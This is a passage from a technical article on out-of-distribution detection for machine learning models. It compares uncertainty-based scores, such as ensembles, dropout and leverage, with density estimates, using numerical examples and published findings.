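All three scores depend on modelling assumptions. An ensemble's disagreement depends on the architecture, starting weights and weight decay. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* reports that, on the PEMS regression dataset, a Gaussian process designed for graphs had much higher epistemic uncertainty than the ensemble and a better negative log-likelihood. MC dropout's uncertainty also depends on the architecture, and on where the engineer applies dropout. Leverage scores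 depend on the choice of features, and the assumptions behind that choice are easy to inspect when the features are the raw inputs but much harder to inspect when they are activations or gradients.

### Does unfamiliarity matter in itself?

Many researchers argue that engineers need warnings of bad predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this goal out-of-model-scope detection. In one example, an image classifier was correct on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9% after an extreme one. If the moderately brightened photographs count as out-of-distribution, a perfect OOD detector would reject all of them and so discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

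They tested six detectors on 27 OOD datasets with two kinds of image classifier. They found that good OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on OOD detection doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing aircraft by camera, also treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

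Paplhám and colleagues make the distinction precise using regret, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. For a Bayesian regression model, the variance of the predicted mean equals the expected regret under squared error. In the straight-line example with 50,000 rows, the low uncertainty at x = 6 correctly indicates almost no regret, and is misleading only if the engineer uses it to judge whether 6 is a familiar input.

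The best score depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to avoid large errors from any cause should reject inputs with high total uncertainty, because noise causes errors too. Only the epistemic part matters if the goal is to avoid errors that a better model could prevent. In Paplhám and colleagues' comparison, which used images with several human labels each, the ranking by regret was largely different from the ranking by OOD detection.

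An uncertainty score tied to the prediction can also stay low when an input is unfamiliar in a harmless way. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) argues that epistemic uncertainty should be high only for OOD inputs that make the model perform worse. In the earlier example of a building with an unfamiliar but irrelevant orientation, an ensemble's members may agree, but they can learn to ignore orientation only if it varies in the training data. If every training building faces north, the networks have no evidence that orientation is irrelevant and may disagree needlessly.

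The reply is convincing for mild shifts, where a model often remains accurate. It is weaker for inputs far from the training data, where low uncertainty is reassuring only if the model's assumptions still hold. For example, a straight-line model's uncertainty doesn't account for the possibility that the true relationship levels off at x = 3, but a measure of distance would at least show that x = 6 is outside the range anyone has checked.

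In lecture notes from 2026, Valdenegro-Toro still calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for OOD detection and recommends the standard deviation of the predictions for regression, but warns that OOD detection remains unsolved and that uncertainty estimates come with no guarantee under real shifts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) offers some support for the method from classification. Of three epistemic measures, mutual information, which measures disagreement between predicted class probabilities, separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though the result may depend on the kind of shift.

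### Measuring the density of the inputs instead

The obvious alternative is to estimate the density of the training data around an input and flag the input if the density is low. This score doesn't shrink merely because there is more data, and it doesn't depend on how the model extrapolates. Valdenegro-Toro calls density estimation the best method in theory but difficult in practice. It is especially hard for images, which have thousands of features, and more feasible for tables with only a few columns.

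Even a perfect density estimate isn't always the best detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86, because values equally far below and above 0 get the same OOD score. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong density, centred far below 0, does better. It gives the highest values the highest OOD scores, which raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible for these data.

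Density also depends on how the engineer records a feature. If floor area is spread evenly between 1 and 100, the density is the same at 2 and 50. If the engineer records the logarithm of the area instead, the density is 25 times as high at 50 as at 2, although the buildings haven't changed. Taking the logarithm can also change how the buildings rank by leverage computed on the raw features.

A density estimate also includes features that don't affect the outcome, so Postels, Blum and colleagues estimate the density of the network's hidden activations. Deeper layers discard more irrelevant information, which makes density estimates from those layers less likely to flag harmless novelty, but they can also discard the differences that identify an OOD input. Training networks to preserve more information about their inputs improved OOD detection, but the scores then indicated performance less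 clearly for inputs close to the training data.

Last-layer leverage is both an uncertainty score and a density score. It is proportional to the variance of a Bayesian last layer, and it ranks inputs by density if the activations follow a single Gaussian. It therefore shares the weaknesses of density scores. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as OOD inputs. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

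They also found that a density model that fitted the activations better could be worse at detecting OOD inputs. On a network trained on ImageNet, they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fitted the familiar data less well, but OOD detection steadily improved. Increasing λ in ridge leverage changes the matrix in the same way, so a larger λ may sometimes help, although the best value depends on the OOD inputs.

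Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that another benchmark's OOD set included a class from the network's training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating inputs, keeping those with low uncertainty, and comparing them with the training data. This check doesn't require choosing OOD data. For the energy table, an engineer could generate random buildings and keep those that the detector doesn't flag. If many of them break the table's surface-area rule, the score fails to detect an obvious kind of unfamiliarity.
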